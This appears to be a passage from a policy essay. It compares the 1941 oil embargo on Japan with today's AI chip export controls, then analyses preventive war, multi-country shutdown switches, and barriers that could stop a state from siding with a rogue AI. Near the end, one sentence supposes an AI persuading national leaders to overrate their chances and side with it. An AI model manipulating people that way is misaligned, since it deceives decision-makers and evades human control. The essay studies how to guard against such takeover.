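Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in September 1940 it allied with Germany and Italy. The United States responded by gradually banning exports of aviation fuel, scrap iron, steel and copper. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of British Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japanese buyers needed official permission to pay for anything.

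Roosevelt didn't mean to stop the oil completely, because he feared that a full embargo would drive Japan to seize the Dutch oil fields. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes how Roosevelt planned to use the permits as a noose and give it "a jerk now and then". But officials in the State and Treasury departments wanted a harder line and refused every application. Roosevelt found out after meeting Churchill in August, and let the refusals stand. Together with British and Dutch measures, the freeze cut Japan's foreign trade by between half and three-quarters.

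Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil. Its reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major campaign. On 6 September Teiichi Suzuki, head of the national planning board, told an imperial conference that liquid fuel would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilian use. Two months later the new prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said the armed forces would have no oil in two years and "ships will stop moving". These estimates were more than a year apart, but both gave Japan's leaders a deadline.

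The leaders mostly doubted that Japan could win a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned about two months beforehand that "we must not start a war with so little chance of success". A paper for the September conference described an American surrender as "well-nigh impossible". It instead offered the hope that Japanese victories in South-East Asia, or the defeat of Britain, would turn the American public against the war.

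But they thought their chances would only get worse. In late 1941 Japan's navy had about 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage. Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, said in September that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or gave in, so it should fight.

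Russett (1967), in *Pearl Harbor*, compares three options for Japan's leaders: do nothing, attack only the British and Dutch colonies, or attack the United States as well. They would have greatly valued taking the colonies unopposed, but thought the Americans were very unlikely to stay out. They also thought doing nothing would be very bad. Attacking the United States seemed better, partly because its fleet at Pearl Harbor was vulnerable.

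Record quotes Scott Sagan's similar conclusion that Japan's leaders had a long, agonised debate over "two repugnant alternatives". Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, cite Sagan for the more general point that weaker states may start wars because they fear their situation will get even worse.

The break-even formula shows how the embargo could have this effect. Suppose Japan's leaders valued a crushing defeat at 0 and keeping their empire at 100, and were sure a failed attack would end in such a defeat. If they valued peace with normal trade at 40, they would have needed a 40 per cent chance of success to attack. If the embargo lowered the value of peace to 10, they would have needed only a 10 per cent chance. If they also thought their chance was 15 per cent in 1941 but would be 5 per cent by 1943, they had a reason to attack at once.

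American officials paid more attention to what would happen to Japan if it attacked. Dean Acheson, who helped turn the freeze into a full embargo, thought any rational Japanese person would expect an attack to end in disaster. He was right about how the war would end, but Japan attacked anyway. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, had warned in early November that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" rather than yield.

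The embargo may not have been the main cause of the war. Record blames Japan's aggression in Asia and thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Japan could have survived without its empire, but its leaders saw giving it up as ruin. Selling Japan oil would also have helped it conquer more of China. The sanctions did succeed in denying Japan capability, because the ban on scrap iron prevented any significant growth in its steel production during the war.

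Japan's leaders gave a clear early warning when they began to discuss the date their oil would run out. The best reply might have been to sell them enough oil to keep peace tolerable and offer terms they could accept. A treaty should state exactly what it withholds and what would end the restriction. Otherwise, officials can turn a partial ban into a total one by refusing permits, as US officials did in 1941.

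### Whether chip controls could have the same effect

The obvious comparison today is between oil and AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, would take the place of the Dutch East Indies.

The comparison is weak in several ways. Ships burn oil, but chips keep working for years, so China's supply won't run out on a particular date. China is also making more of its own chips, and its companies have built open models that are only months behind the best closed ones. The freeze of 1941 hit most of Japan's foreign trade, while chip controls mainly affect one industry.

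Taking Taiwan also wouldn't give China a reliable supply of chips. TSMC's factories depend on ASML's Dutch-made machines, and an invasion might wreck the factories. Export controls could still make war slightly more likely, because China has less to lose from the factories' destruction if it can't buy TSMC's best chips.

China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so it is hard to tell how much the chips matter. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), China's state news agency wrote that Xi pressed Trump over Taiwan, and that Trump said Washington did not back the island's independence.

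Four days earlier, the United States and nine other countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain that depends less on China. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The ten countries agreed to find more suppliers, protect sensitive technology and set up five working groups.

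So far, the AI security declaration signed by the U.S. and nine other countries is much milder than the oil embargo. It doesn't automatically create trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that the declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and that some EU members fear the American rules are too broad.

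China's official response was mild too. In the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings", but made no threats. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, was harsher, accusing the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain".

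China is also building its own group. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* reports that 29 countries signed an agreement with China to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. If the Chinese government is starting an international organisation, it presumably expects to survive long enough to run it.

Relations between Washington and Beijing are also fairly good. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported their agreement in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and hugging in November, although they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. BIS tightened its chip rules the day they met, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new curbs would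 test the détente. Friendly meetings prove little, since Japan and the United States were still negotiating in November 1941. But China's leaders face no deadline, so they have much less reason to gamble.

The November rule may still be wrong to limit how many chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. The owners can turn those chips off, so a country that depends on them has something to lose by starting a war. Supervised rental might be safer than a complete ban, provided it doesn't help the renter build something dangerous first.

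### The fear of a rival's breakthrough

A government could fear a rival's progress more than a shortage of chips. Katzke and Futerman consider a superintelligence that could stop another country from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that expected its rival to build one would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might strike first, attacking the rival's data centres and chip factories, perhaps with conventional weapons or cyberattacks in the hope of keeping the war small.

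Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese and Russian planners have good reason to take such statements seriously.

Katzke and Futerman think a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win. They consider secrecy unlikely, and the case for racing assumes that rivals understand the stakes. That leaves only the rivals' belief that they can still win, which effective chip controls would weaken. The small gap between open and closed models makes denial less effective, but it also gives China's leaders reason to think they are still in the race, so it may help to keep the peace.

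All this is theory, and it depends on superintelligence giving its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman assume this only to show that racing would be dangerous even if its supporters were right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also list preventive war among the dangers of a race, but like Wildeford and Delaney, they doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else.

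An early sign of danger would be officials describing a rival's lead as permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is more plausible when the leading country can't credibly promise not to dominate others. Giving rivals an early veto over the largest training runs would help make that promise credible.

### Who controls the off switch

Controls strong enough to stop a desperate government would also work on everyone else. Countries that could turn off any data centre in the world could use that power to win trade disputes or hold poorer countries back. Katzke and Futerman raise a similar objection to a national superintelligence project, which they think would give the people controlling it more power than democratic checks could contain. A government that knew where every large group of chips was and what each was running could also use that knowledge against its own critics.

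Abusing the controls could create the desperation they are meant to guard against. Record describes how Japan's leaders refused to depend on "the whims of Washington" for oil. A country whose hospitals and power grid depended on foreign chip licences might feel the same way, especially if the countries issuing them kept making new demands.

One safeguard is to divide control of the switch. Suppose five countries hold keys, and any three can order a shutdown. Each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a shutdown in a real emergency and a 5 per cent chance of supporting an abusive one. If they decide independently, the group will act in 99 per cent of real emergencies, and the chance of an abusive shutdown falls to about 0.1 per cent. Requiring all five to agree would almost rule out abuse, but the group would fail to act in about 41 per cent of real emergencies.

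If three of the five are close allies that always vote together, the risk of abuse goes back up to 5 per cent, so it matters a great deal which countries hold the keys. China would be unlikely to accept five signatories of the San Francisco Declaration as the key holders.

The treaty could also limit what the keyholders may do. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that attacks an AI project must state publicly what would make it stop. A shutdown clause could likewise require the keyholders to state what would make them end a shutdown. It could also exempt hospitals and make every shutdown expire after a few days unless the keyholders renewed it. The clause should apply to the keyholders' own chips too, because countries are more careful with a power that others can use against them. An early sign of abuse would be a keyholder seeking an exemption for itself or mentioning the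 switch in an unrelated dispute.

None of these rules would help if most keyholders wanted to abuse their power. Someone who thinks this is more likely than a desperate government handing its army to an AI should prefer weaker controls.

### Denial, assurance and threats compared

The table compares the three policies for the secure, losing and doomed states in the earlier calculations. In every row, other countries threaten to punish a failed attempt, and each state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance they will do so. The offer is worth 50 points, and the leaders think there is an even chance that it will be kept. The three barriers each stop 80 per cent of attempts. An attempt has a 0.8 per cent chance of success if the barriers are independent, and about 11 per cent if a single cause might remove them all.

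| Policy | Secure state | Losing state | Doomed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat alone | Needs an 82% chance of success to try | Needs 5% | Needs 0.5% |
| Threat and offer | Needs 82% | Needs 18% | Needs 15% |
| Threat and independent barriers | Obeys | Obeys | Tries |
| Threat and barriers with a shared weakness | Obeys | Tries | Tries |
| Threat, offer and barriers with a shared weakness | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |

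The offer doesn't affect the secure state, which already expects more than 50 points if it obeys. That state needs a different assurance, that nobody will attack it while it obeys.

The barriers with a shared weakness stop about 89 in 100 attempts even when they dissuade nobody from trying, whereas a threat that leaders ignore stops none.

Combining a doubtful offer with leaky barriers can restrain even the doomed state. With the offer available, the state needs a 15 per cent chance of success to justify siding with the AI, and the barriers leave it with only 11 per cent. The margin is small enough that if the AI persuaded the leaders their chance was 20 per cent, they would reject the offer and side with the AI.

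Denial could also make a secure state more dangerous. If harsh controls lowered its baseline from 90 to 30, its break-even chance would fall from 82 to about 18 per cent. It would still obey if the barriers kept its chance of success at 11 per cent. But a great power that makes its own chips and trains its own models is already past two of the three barriers.
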